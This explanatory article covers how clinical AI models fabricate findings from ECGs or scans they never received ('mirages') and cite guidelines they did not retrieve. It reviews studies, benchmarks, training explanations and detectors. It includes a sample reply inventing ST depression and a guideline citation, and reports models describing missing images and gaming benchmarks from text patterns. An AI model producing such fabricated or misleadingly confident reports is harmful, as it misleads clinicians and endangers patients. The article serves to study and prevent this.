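# How clinical AI handles missing patient data and guidelines it has not retrieved

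## What a clinical language model is given and what it may claim

A clinical language model is a language model used for medical tasks, such as summarising a patient's record, drafting a discharge letter, or answering a clinician's question about what to do next. To answer such a question, it draws on medical knowledge and data about the patient, such as the doctor's note, blood results and ECG (electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Many systems now look up the medical knowledge in a collection of guidelines when they receive a question.

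A clinical language model may lack the patient data or the guideline it needs. The ECG may still be on the machine that recorded it, or the hospital may never have added the relevant guideline to the collection the model searches. The model can still describe the ECG or cite the guideline, as confidently as it writes the rest of its answer. A clinician who acts on that answer is relying on something the model either made up or learned from training material of uncertain date.

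### The model and its input

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and 1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, define the prompt as the complete input, meaning the instructions, the question and any accompanying documents or data. The context window is the largest amount of text, input and output together, that the model can process at once. The model cannot use information outside the prompt unless it learned that information in training or can call a tool to fetch it.

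A multimodal model takes in more than text. The World Health Organization describes large multi-modal models as systems that can accept one or more types of data input, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Many medical multimodal models are vision-language models, which process images and text jointly. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one common design, in which an image encoder extracts features from the scan, a connecting component converts these into "visual tokens", and the language model receives the tokens together with the text of the prompt.

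An ECG can be given to the model in the same way. *CAMEL* (Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that cuts each lead of the ECG (each electrical view of the heart) into one-second segments. An encoder turns each segment into a vector of the same length as a text token's vector. These vectors go into the input sequence between markers for the start and end of each lead and of the whole ECG, with ordinary text before or after them. A standard ten-second, twelve-lead ECG therefore takes up 120 tokens, plus the markers.

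If nobody attaches an ECG, the model's input sequence is shorter and has no placeholder where the tracing would have been. Unless someone states in the prompt that no ECG was provided, the model can infer this only from the absence of ECG tokens.

The application (the ordinary software around the model) assembles a new prompt for each question from the developer's instructions, the note, the laboratory values, any image or ECG that has arrived, any guideline passages a search has fetched, and the clinician's question. Suppose a 58-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with two hours of pressing chest pain. The note lists high blood pressure and a high-sensitivity troponin T of 31 ng/L, above the laboratory's upper limit of 14. Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. The note has no information about whether the patient takes anticoagulant drugs.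 No ECG has reached the application, and the note doesn't show whether anyone has recorded one. The clinician asks what the ECG shows and what the guideline recommends.

That question does not supply an ECG, though on the screen it may look as if it did. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), which concerns a platform for searching hospital records, draws a useful distinction in its scheme for classifying prompts. An instruction to review the laboratory results and imaging reports names inputs, while an instruction to include imaging in the answer only describes the output the user wants. Even when an instruction names inputs, the application still has to supply the data.

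### Why the model fills the gap

A language model has no separate mode for missing data. It continues a text with words that are probable given that text, and as Sharpton and colleagues explain, the same mechanism produces accurate and fabricated content with equal confidence. In the training text, a request to describe an ECG was presumably followed by a description far more often than by a remark that there was no ECG, so a description is the probable continuation even when the prompt contains no ECG. The rest of the prompt also affects the description. If it mentions chest pain and a raised troponin, words about abnormal ST segments (the part of the tracing that shifts when heart muscle lacks blood) become more likely. The invented finding therefore tends to fit the case, which makes it harder to notice.

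Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that training on next-word prediction creates a pressure towards false statements even when the training text contains no errors. A model can learn regularities such as grammar because they recur constantly, but arbitrary facts follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A particular patient's ECG from this morning doesn't occur in the training data at all, so the model can get it only from the prompt.

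Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and here Kalai and colleagues point to a second cause, the scoring of tests. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can gain a point and can never lose one. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining scores zero. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has the expected score

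*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 3 points, it pays only above 75% confidence. Developers choose between models partly by their scores, so the scoring rule affects which habits survive into the product.

Abstention means declining to answer, in whole or in part. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

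The literature defines hallucination in several ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mainly use the word for plausible falsehoods, but mention that it also commonly means output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it more broadly for any fluent content that is unsupported, incorrect or internally inconsistent. The broad sense, in which a hallucination is generated content that the model's input or the facts do not support, suits clinical work best. A mirage, the description of an image that the model never received, is a special case in which the input itself is invented.

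### Looking up guidelines

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model medical knowledge when it is asked a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) presented it as a combination of two memories. Parametric memory is what the model has learned and stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Non-parametric memory is an external index that a program can search, which in that paper was an index of Wikipedia. The medical version described in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) replaces Wikipedia with guidelines, journal articles and hospital protocols.

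1. Split the documents. Developers cut each one into short passages, or chunks. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* started from 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, and cut them into chunks of at most 500 tokens with a 20% overlap. The overlap guards against losing a recommendation that happens to straddle a cut.

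2. Index the chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores them.

3. Fetch passages for the question. The same embedding model converts the question into a vector **q**, and the search ranks each chunk vector **c** by closeness. A common measure is cosine similarity, **q**·**c** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**c**‖), which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The search returns the *k* best chunks. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* set *k* at 5. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* set it at 20 and ranked chunks on matching words as well as on meaning.

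4. Answer from the passages. The application places the fetched chunks in the prompt beside the question, and the model generates its reply.

The corpus is the whole searchable collection. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* defines its corpus as all the chunks from 22,135 hospital articles. The retrieval set is the few chunks from the corpus that the search returns for one question. Parametric knowledge is what the model can reproduce from training without being given a document. A guideline can be in the corpus without being retrieved, and parametric knowledge can include guidelines that are missing from the corpus and lack guidelines that are in it.

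In the chest pain case, the hospital's corpus has a guideline on atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. It has none on acute coronary syndromes, which are emergencies, such as heart attack, in which the blood supply to the heart muscle suddenly falls. The search still returns five passages, because a top-*k* search returns the highest-ranked passages however poorly they match, unless developers set a minimum score. The prompt then contains text about stroke risk and heart rate control, some of which may mention chest pain but none of which answers the question.

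The model's parametric knowledge very likely includes a good deal about heart attacks. The study of angiographic prediction lists among its documents the 2025 guideline on the subject from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and partner societies. A model may be able to name this guideline, but the text it reproduces under that name could be the current recommendation, a superseded one from an earlier edition, or a blend of several, and a reader can't tell which from the wording of the reply.

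### The two limits

The input limit prohibits a clinical language model from reporting a finding based on patient data that the application did not supply. The citation limit, also called retrieval-bounded citation, prohibits it from citing a guideline that the search did not retrieve for the question at hand.

A finding here is a statement about this patient, such as "The ECG shows ST elevation." A statement such as "ST elevation would call for urgent treatment" is general medicine, so the model can make it without a tracing. If the note had said "ECG: sinus rhythm, no ST changes", the model could report that the note said so, but could not claim to have interpreted the tracing. Anything the note does not mention, such as the anticoagulant, is unknown, which is different from absent or normal.

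The citation limit restricts only when the model may name a source as authority for a statement. Developers can decide separately whether the model may offer general knowledge without a citation, and some will want to forbid that too.

A true statement can break either limit. Suppose the model replies that the ECG shows sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. This may well be correct, since many patients with chest pain are in sinus rhythm, but it breaks the input limit because nothing in the prompt indicates the patient's rhythm. Similarly, if the model cites the 2025 guideline on acute coronary syndromes and reproduces its recommendation accurately, it still breaks the citation limit because no passage from that guideline was in the retrieval set. Neither statement would count as a hallucination under the narrow definition, which covers only plausible falsehoods.

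A correct guess is still a problem because the clinician cannot tell it from a wrong one, and a guess of sinus rhythm will be right often enough that clinicians will come to trust it. Penalizing wrong answers does not solve this. If 80% of such patients were in sinus rhythm, a model facing a penalty of 3 points would still score best by guessing it every time, and would miss every patient who was not. The limits on what a model may claim therefore depend on what information it received rather than on how probable the statement is. The application also has a record of what it put into the prompt, so software can check a reply against that record without knowing the truth about the patient.

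A reply that stays within both limits can still be wrong. The model can misreport a troponin value it received, or cite a retrieved passage for a claim the passage does not support.

### Two replies to the same question

A reply to the clinician that oversteps might run as follows.

> The ECG shows sinus rhythm with ST depression in leads V4 to V6. With a troponin of 31 ng/L, this indicates a heart attack without ST elevation. The 2025 ACC/AHA guideline on acute coronary syndromes recommends coronary angiography within 24 hours.

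Only the troponin comes from the prompt. The ECG findings break the input limit, citing the guideline breaks the citation limit, and the diagnosis depends on the invented ECG. If the real ECG showed ST elevation, the patient would probably need a blocked artery opened at once, and waiting up to 24 hours for angiography could destroy heart muscle. The reply doesn't look wrong, because it is specific and cites a guideline that exists.

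A reply that keeps both limits could read:

> The input contains no ECG, so this answer cannot describe one. The note gives a high-sensitivity troponin T of 31 ng/L, above the laboratory's limit of 14. The retrieved passages cover atrial fibrillation, not acute coronary syndromes, so this answer cites no guideline. The patient needs an ECG now if nobody has recorded one, and any existing tracing needs immediate review. Urgent assessment should not wait for this system.

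The wording about guidelines is deliberately limited to the passages the model received. From the prompt alone, the model cannot determine whether a guideline is missing from the corpus or is in the corpus but ranked below the top five. To make a claim about the whole corpus, it would need the application to supply a list of the contents. The advice to record an ECG comes from parametric knowledge, and the reply cites no source for it.

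The reply also does roughly what Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, ask of diagnostic systems. When a required type of data is missing or degraded, they want the system to use a validated fallback, warn of uncertainty or abstain rather than give an unqualified conclusion. They also expect a useful clinical assistant to ask for what is missing. Here the reply abstains only in part, since it reports the troponin that was in the note. A system that refused the whole question because there was no ECG would also have kept both limits, but it would have withheld a troponin result that the clinician could use. That would be a false abstention, because the input was sufficient to report the troponin.

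## Describing an ECG or scan that was never supplied

The overstepping reply to the chest pain question presented ST depression as an observation, although no ECG had been supplied. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named this behaviour. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes a non-existent visual input without expressing uncertainty, acknowledging that the image is missing or presenting the description as hypothetical. The reply "No ECG is attached, but patients like this often have ST depression" would not be a mirage.

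They distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as unsupported details inside a valid frame, such as an invented reference in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photograph. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because everything that follows is based on an image that does not exist. The broad definition of hallucination given earlier already includes mirages, so the narrower term is useful only if mirages need separate treatment.

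### No image, the wrong image, and invented findings in a real one

Describing an image that the prompt doesn't contain fits the definition exactly. Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret a chest X-ray without attaching one, and it returned a report under the usual headings that found no acute abnormality. Asked about a missing MRI scan, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the left half of the brain. When the missing image was a tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with the microscopic features a textbook would list. These replies are worded no differently from readings of real images. The chest X-ray report may be the most dangerous, since an alarming finding would at least prompt someone to look at the scan.

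A black rectangle or another patient's scan is harder to classify, because the model did receive an image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) apply the term "mirage" to both cases, reasoning that the model treats an empty or unrelated image as the evidence the question was about. They report that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images of the same kind (such as one chest X-ray in place of another) and 23.7% of wrong images of a different kind. These rates do not cover prompts with no image.

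*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example that fits the definition even less clearly. The model Aya-Vision-32B was asked what the opacities in front of the right kidney were. Given an unrelated picture, it answered that they appeared to be calcifications. Given a blank image, it answered that they were not clearly identifiable and might be bowel gas or artifacts. The paper counts both replies as mirages, although the second expresses uncertainty. That seems right for clinical purposes, because the uncertainty was about what the opacities were, not whether the image showed any.

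There is also no sharp line between a blank image and a poor one. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), the researchers degraded medical images step by step and recorded when MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, stopped answering. On retinal photographs from the APTOS dataset that it had read correctly when intact, the model still answered 64.8% of the time at the noise level the researchers took as the breaking point, but only 16.0% of the time at the equivalent level of blur. They call these figures mirage rates, but the term is loose because some of the answers were correct and a noisy photograph can still contain usable information.

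The definition excludes cases where a model invents findings in an image it was given. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 180 images, divided equally between radiographs, CT and MRI. Two radiologists had chosen each image because it clearly showed the decisive abnormality. Every model read every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint. In 1,875 of the 2,520 assessments (74.4%), the model reported at least one finding that was absent from the image. The researchers tested older models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between December 2024 and March 2025, so the figure is no guide to the rate in current systems.

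Newer models still invent findings, at least on images designed to mislead them. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on 40 synthetic photographs of harmless features that resemble signs of disease. When shown only the photographs, the models reported a clinically significant abnormality that was not there in 25% to 37.5% of cases. This rose to between 45% and 57.5% when the researchers added a real chest X-ray suggesting the disease. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain in one photograph, then called the same mark a bruise when the accompanying X-ray suggested an injury. The percentages are rough because the study used only 40 photographs and another language model judged the answers. *ECG-R1* (2026) reports that severe hallucinations are widespread when multimodal models interpret real ECGs.

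Context had the opposite effect in the radiology study, where adding the patient's details lowered the share of answers with fabricated findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. The two results are compatible if models shift their description of an image towards whatever the rest of the prompt makes likely. The patients' complaints were genuine, so shifting towards them usually helped, whereas Banerjee and colleagues had chosen misleading X-rays. Von der Stück and colleagues also found that the models' answers often explicitly attributed the diagnosis to symptoms or demographics, without mentioning any feature of the image.

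A model that ignores a supplied X-ray and bases its description on the patient's complaint makes much the same error as a model that describes an X-ray it never received. Software can detect only the second error from its record of the prompt, which shows whether an X-ray was included but not whether the model used it or described it correctly.

### Testing models with the images removed

To measure how often mirages occur, Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0. It has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to number plates and satellite views. Every question refers to an image that is not supplied, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent the questions through the developers' APIs with no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that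 could otherwise pass as general knowledge. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

The average rate across the categories was above 60% for the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The work appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and had not yet passed peer review when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

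The judge is a weak point because it looked for an acknowledgement but did not check whether the reply described an image. It would therefore also have counted a general answer that never mentioned a picture as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues reused the judge's wording with a smaller model, gpt-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels. The smaller model caught 96% of the mirages, but only about 48% of the answers it flagged were mirages. Much of that error probably comes from their wrong-image cases, where a judge given only the reply cannot determine whether it describes the picture supplied. Phantom-0 supplies no picture, so its rates are likely to be less inflated.

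The models produced mirages more often when the researchers told them to "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", a kind of prompt that developers commonly use to improve accuracy when images are present. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Telling a model to rely on an image evidently does not make it check that there is one. The instruction may even lead the model to assume an image is present, since people seldom write such a sentence without attaching something.

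In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues examined what the mirages contain. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an ECG, a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a pathology slide and a skin mole, and to give a final diagnosis for each, without supplying any images. They ran each request 200 times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while generating text. For the ECG, heart attack with ST elevation was among the most common diagnoses. "Normal" and no diagnosis were also frequent, but across the five kinds of image the diseases together outnumbered them.

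The prompt in this experiment began with "number of image attachments: 1", although no image was attached. The researchers included the line to imitate the information that software adds when an image is present. The results therefore don't separate the model's tendency to invent an image from its tendency to accept a false statement in the prompt, and they cannot show how often Gemini 3 Pro would diagnose a heart attack for a clinician who forgot to attach the ECG. The prompt also asked for a final diagnosis in a fixed format, which pushed the model towards giving one.

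The main Phantom-0 test did not include the false line, so the average above 60% does not depend on it. The line also does not explain the content of the answers, since it states that an image exists but not what the image shows. The same situation can arise in practice, because an application may write "1 attachment" into the prompt from a template or a database entry even though the upload fails. When Asadi and colleagues added a similar line to the Phantom-0 questions, mirage rates rose sharply. The added line also removed most of the advantage of the developers' consumer chat interfaces, which otherwise detected missing images more often than the APIs did.

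In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave the same prompt, including its false line, to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three mostly declined to give a diagnosis when the prompt did not describe a patient, so the false line does not force a mirage. However, his output format explicitly allowed the model to leave the diagnosis blank, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. Adding a patient description could change the outcome. Claude answered melanoma in 94 of 100 runs when the prompt said that a 65-year-old white man was asking about a "skin mole", but declined in all 100 when the prompt said "skin lesion" instead.

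In 62 of those 94 melanoma answers, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still named the disease. Vohra calls this a hedged mirage. The original definition excludes these answers because they acknowledge the missing image, but the input limit does not exclude them. Hospital software that copies only the diagnosis field into a record would leave out the acknowledgment.

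Whether a model refuses to answer when an image is missing can also depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a non-medical test of reasoning about scenes from several views, three open models never refused a question when they were given no images. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A model that refuses to read a missing chest X-ray may therefore still describe a missing ECG.

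### Why accuracy scores hide the failure

A hospital choosing between models is likely to look at benchmark scores, and a high score on questions about images seems to show that a model can read them. To test this, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images and computed a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

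On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

Part of that is luck. In this test, the medical benchmark VQA-RAD consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and random guessing gets about half of those right. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 71% (50 divided by 70). The average also includes some lower scores. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscopy, the paper reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 correctly without images. That is 32%, against 68.8% with them, so it kept less than half of its accuracy. This appears to contradict the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy added by images for every pairing of model and benchmark.

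The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They removed every image. On questions held back from training, the model outperformed all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled readings of an X-ray.

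The text model had studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which wrong options the question writers favour and which findings usually turn out to be absent. The radiologists had no chance to learn these patterns. The result shows that the benchmark contains enough of them to earn a high score, but not that a text model is better at radiology. The patterns would be useless in a hospital, because a clinician's question has no list of options and a patient's findings do not follow a question writer's habits.

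Asadi and colleagues also propose a way of cleaning a benchmark. They remove every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the image, then test all the models on the remaining questions with images. This left 240 of MicroVQA's questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. The filter has presumably left many questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, so 15.4% is no better than 61.5% as an absolute measure of how well the model reads images. The researchers recommend the method only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

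The researchers then tested the effect of telling a model that the image was gone. In what they call mirage mode, GPT-5.1 received an ordinary question about an image without the image. In guess mode, they also told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried, even though the model had no image in either mode. On the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the model did better in mirage mode on 23 and worse on five.

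Asadi and colleagues think this shows the model operating in two ways. In their view, when the prompt implies an image, the model draws on all the patterns associated with similar questions, including ones no human would notice. When told to guess, it reasons more cautiously from the words of the question. The experiment alone cannot establish this, because it tested one model and the added instruction also asked for reasons for the answer, which may itself have affected accuracy. It does show that plainly stating that an image is missing changes what a model produces. It also means that developers who use guess mode to find questions answerable without images will miss some of them.

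### Why training produces mirages

Ahmed and colleagues argue that mirages follow from the way developers train vision-language models. Their first proposition concerns models that ignore the image. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the correct answer. Training tries to minimise the average of

−log *p*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This average, the loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones (a result known as Gibbs' inequality). For a model that uses the image, the lowest possible loss is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the entropy or remaining uncertainty about the answer when one has both question and image. For a model that ignores the image, it is *H*(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty when one has only the question. The gap between the two is

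*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

The conditional mutual information on the right-hand side measures how much information the image adds when the question is already known. If it is small, the model can ignore the image and do almost as well.

Suppose a model is trained to answer the question "Is there a pneumothorax?", meaning air between the lung and the chest wall. The answer is no for 95% of the X-rays in the training data, and each X-ray settles the matter. A perfect reader has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the X-ray and always assigns "no" a probability of 95% has an average loss of only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split and it assigned each a probability of 50%. If it always gave the more likely answer, it would be right 19 times out of 20 but would miss every pneumothorax.

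Ahmed and colleagues conclude from this that the training loss cannot identify whether a model relies on the image. That is slightly too strong, since using the image still lowers the loss whenever the image adds useful information. They have another reason to expect training to produce a model that makes little use of the image. The language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any images, so it can predict many answers well from the start, which leaves little error for the image-processing part to correct.

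The argument applies better to some data than to others. Across the ten domains studied, which included radiographs, documents and video frames, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. But having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. In the domain with the 77-point gain, a model that ignored images would have done badly, so the first proposition gives little reason to expect such a model there.

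The second proposition concerns the case in which there is no valid image, and it does not depend on how much images usually add. Training examples pair a question with the image it is about. The loss is an average over those examples, so it does not depend on what the model would do with a missing or unrelated image, and training never corrects that behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues then suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

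*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v* ≈ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*₀).

The left side is the probability of answer *a* to question *q* when there is no image. Inside the integral, *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the probability of image *v* given the question, as estimated from the training data, and *v*₀ is the most likely image. In other words, the model imputes an image and answers as if it had received it.

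Most ECGs in training data are probably abnormal, because people publish tracings that are worth looking at. An imputed ECG would therefore tend to be abnormal too, especially when the question mentions chest pain. This would explain why Gemini 3 Pro often reported heart attacks when tested, and why Vohra's diagnoses changed with the patient's age, sex and race.

Only the first half of the second proposition is a mathematical result, and it holds only for training data without missing or mismatched images. The averaging is an assumption. The approximation at the end is doubtful because the 200 runs produced a spread of diagnoses, which looks more like sampling from many possible images than describing the most likely one. The proposition also does not explain why a model declines in some cases. Claude answered melanoma when the prompt said "mole" but refused when it said "lesion", which suggests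 that developers have trained some models to decline, but that the refusal depends on superficial wording. This later training affects whether a model answers, and imputation may explain what it describes when it does.

One experiment supports the claim about missing supervision. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary questions paired with the correct images, and its mirage rate on black and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The extra training had removed most of the model's tendency to decline. Their method, TIDE, adds black and wrong images to the training data with a refusal as the correct response.

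### What researchers have found inside the models

A model's reply alone will not reveal whether it ignored an image it was given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues therefore looked for signs of this in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes its input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports their results for two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

The researchers ran each question with and without its image. If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply with the image as mirage-like, since the image apparently made no difference. If the model's reply without the image was that it could not answer, they labelled the reply with the image as genuine. They also paraphrased each question four times. Sometimes a paraphrase changed the label, which gave them a mirage-like reply and a genuine reply to nearly the same question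 about the same image. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

On VQA-RAD's radiology questions, the probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance was 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies reached 62% and 59%, so the activations carry some information about mirages that the wording does not. Another probe, which used the change in activations between the runs with and without the image, reached 97% and 96%. However, this probe may largely be detecting refusals, because a reply counted as genuine only if the model had declined to answer in the run without the image.

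Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two different causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text without using any visual information, or it may build an internal representation of an image that does not exist, which they call a spurious image. To separate the two, they measured how much the text of a question raises the probability of the correct answer *a*, compared with an empty prompt:

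log *p*(*a* | question) − log *p*(*a* | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of the radiology questions did not help the model find the correct answer, yet the model still produced mirages on them, so the researchers infer that it relied on a spurious image.

That inference is plausible but indirect. Text patterns in a question can lead to a confident wrong answer without any internal image. The researchers also detected no signal of mirages in the vision encoder or the component connecting it to the language model. If spurious images exist, they seem to form in the layers that process text and image together. The researchers call their account a hypothesis, and testing it would require altering the relevant activations to see whether the mirages stop.

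## Stopping an answer when the image or ECG is missing or wrong

Models do not reliably detect a missing ECG, so developers need other ways to stop mirages. They can use ordinary code to check the files before the model runs, use a separate detector to compare the image with the question, or further train the model to decline to answer. Detectors and training catch some wrong images a file check would miss, but they also block answers the clinician should have received.

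### Checking the file before the model runs

In the chest pain case, the application assembled the prompt, so it can list every file it included. If the list contains no ECG, code can withhold the ECG part of the question or add a sentence saying the prompt has none. This requires no medical judgement and doesn't depend on how the clinician words the question, as a model's refusal can.

Adding the sentence may not be enough, because the model could still produce the hedged mirages that Vohra found. The application should therefore leave the ECG fields of its output empty whenever the file list contains no ECG, whatever the model writes.

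The code has to count the actual files, because the attachment count in a database entry may be wrong. It also has to open each file, because an interrupted upload can leave a file that exists but holds no usable recording. For a standard ECG, it can confirm that there are twelve leads of the expected length and that they aren't all flat.

The code can then check the image's labels. Hospital scanners generally save images in the DICOM format, which stores the patient's identifier, the type of examination and the date with the image. The application can stop if the image belongs to a different patient from the record the clinician has open, or if it comes from a different test from the one named in the question, such as a CT scan instead of an ECG. It could also warn that the only ECG on file is a year old.

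Code that compares labels does not examine the image. If a nurse records an ECG while the machine still shows the previous patient's details, the file carries the wrong name and will pass the check when someone opens that previous patient's record. A phone photograph of a paper tracing usually has no patient label in its file. Both files open normally and contain an ECG, so the code cannot reject them based on format. Ahmed and colleagues describe misrouted studies and outdated screenshots as particularly dangerous, because the model's answer looks just like an answer about the right image.

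The software in *Detect Before You Leap* instead replaces a missing file with a black image, and a later step detects that the image is blank and rejects it. This avoids a separate check for missing files, but the system's standard refusal is "I cannot answer based on the given image", which wrongly implies that someone supplied an image. A clinician needs to know whether to look for a missing file or replace a faulty one, so the separate check seems worth having.

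### Comparing the image with the question

If the labels do not reveal that an image is wrong, software has to examine the image's content. *Detect Before You Leap* proposes a detector called TC-LIA (Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment), which estimates whether an image contains anything relevant to the question. It runs separately from the model that answers. The detector uses CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and a matching caption similar vectors, without training it further.

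TC-LIA first checks for blank images. It measures how much the brightness varies across the whole image and between its parts, and rejects images with almost no variation. On the benchmark, this step caught all 4,751 blank images and wrongly rejected 120 real ones, mostly microscope images and documents with little contrast. However, every blank image in the test was completely black, which made them easy to catch. An ECG sheet with a printed grid but no tracing has much more variation and might pass.

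The next step compares the question with regions of the image. CLIP divides the image into small patches and processes them through 32 layers. At each layer, TC-LIA converts every patch into a vector in the same space as the question's vector, computes the cosine similarity between each patch and the question, and averages the ten highest values. The researchers expected this average to rise in the later layers only when the image contains what the question asks about. On five of the question sets, the average was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the early layers for both relevant and irrelevant images. In the later layers, it reached about 0.20 for relevant images and stayed at 0.12 to 0.14 for irrelevant ones.

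TC-LIA then computes a weighted score,

score = 0.50*f* + 0.25*s* + 0.15*g* + 0.10*b*.

Here *f* is the similarity between the question and the whole image after the last layer, and *s* is the average of the per-layer numbers over the last 16 layers. The gain *g* is *s* minus the average over the first 16 layers, and *b* is the slope of a straight line fitted to all 32 numbers. Suppose a relevant image has *f* = 0.27, *s* = 0.20, *g* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.003. Its score is 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.012 + 0.0003, or about 0.20. An irrelevant image with *f* = 0.15, *s* = 0.13, *g* = 0.01 and a slope near zero scores about 0.11. The system lets the model answer if the score is above a threshold and refuses otherwise.

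In this example, *f* supplies more than two thirds of the relevant image's score, and the published results suggest that the other terms add little. Given one matching and one mismatched image-question pair, *f* alone ranks the matching pair higher 82.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the full score. When the researchers used each measure to sort inputs into relevant, irrelevant and blank, the full score was correct slightly more often (83.5% against 82.1%). A developer who wants a simple detector could reasonably use the final similarity without the layers.

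In the optional ensemble, the prompt also asks the answering model to label the image as related, unrelated or blank before it answers. A conventional classifier, trained on 4,000 labelled examples, combines this label with the TC-LIA quantities, the brightness measurements and an estimate of whether the image is medical. The system releases the answer only if the classifier's result is "related". TC-LIA alone can run before the model and avoid generating an answer when it rejects the image, but the ensemble has to wait for the model's reply. The extra processing adds about 0.17 seconds to a question that takes the model 2.7 seconds.

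### How much the detector catches

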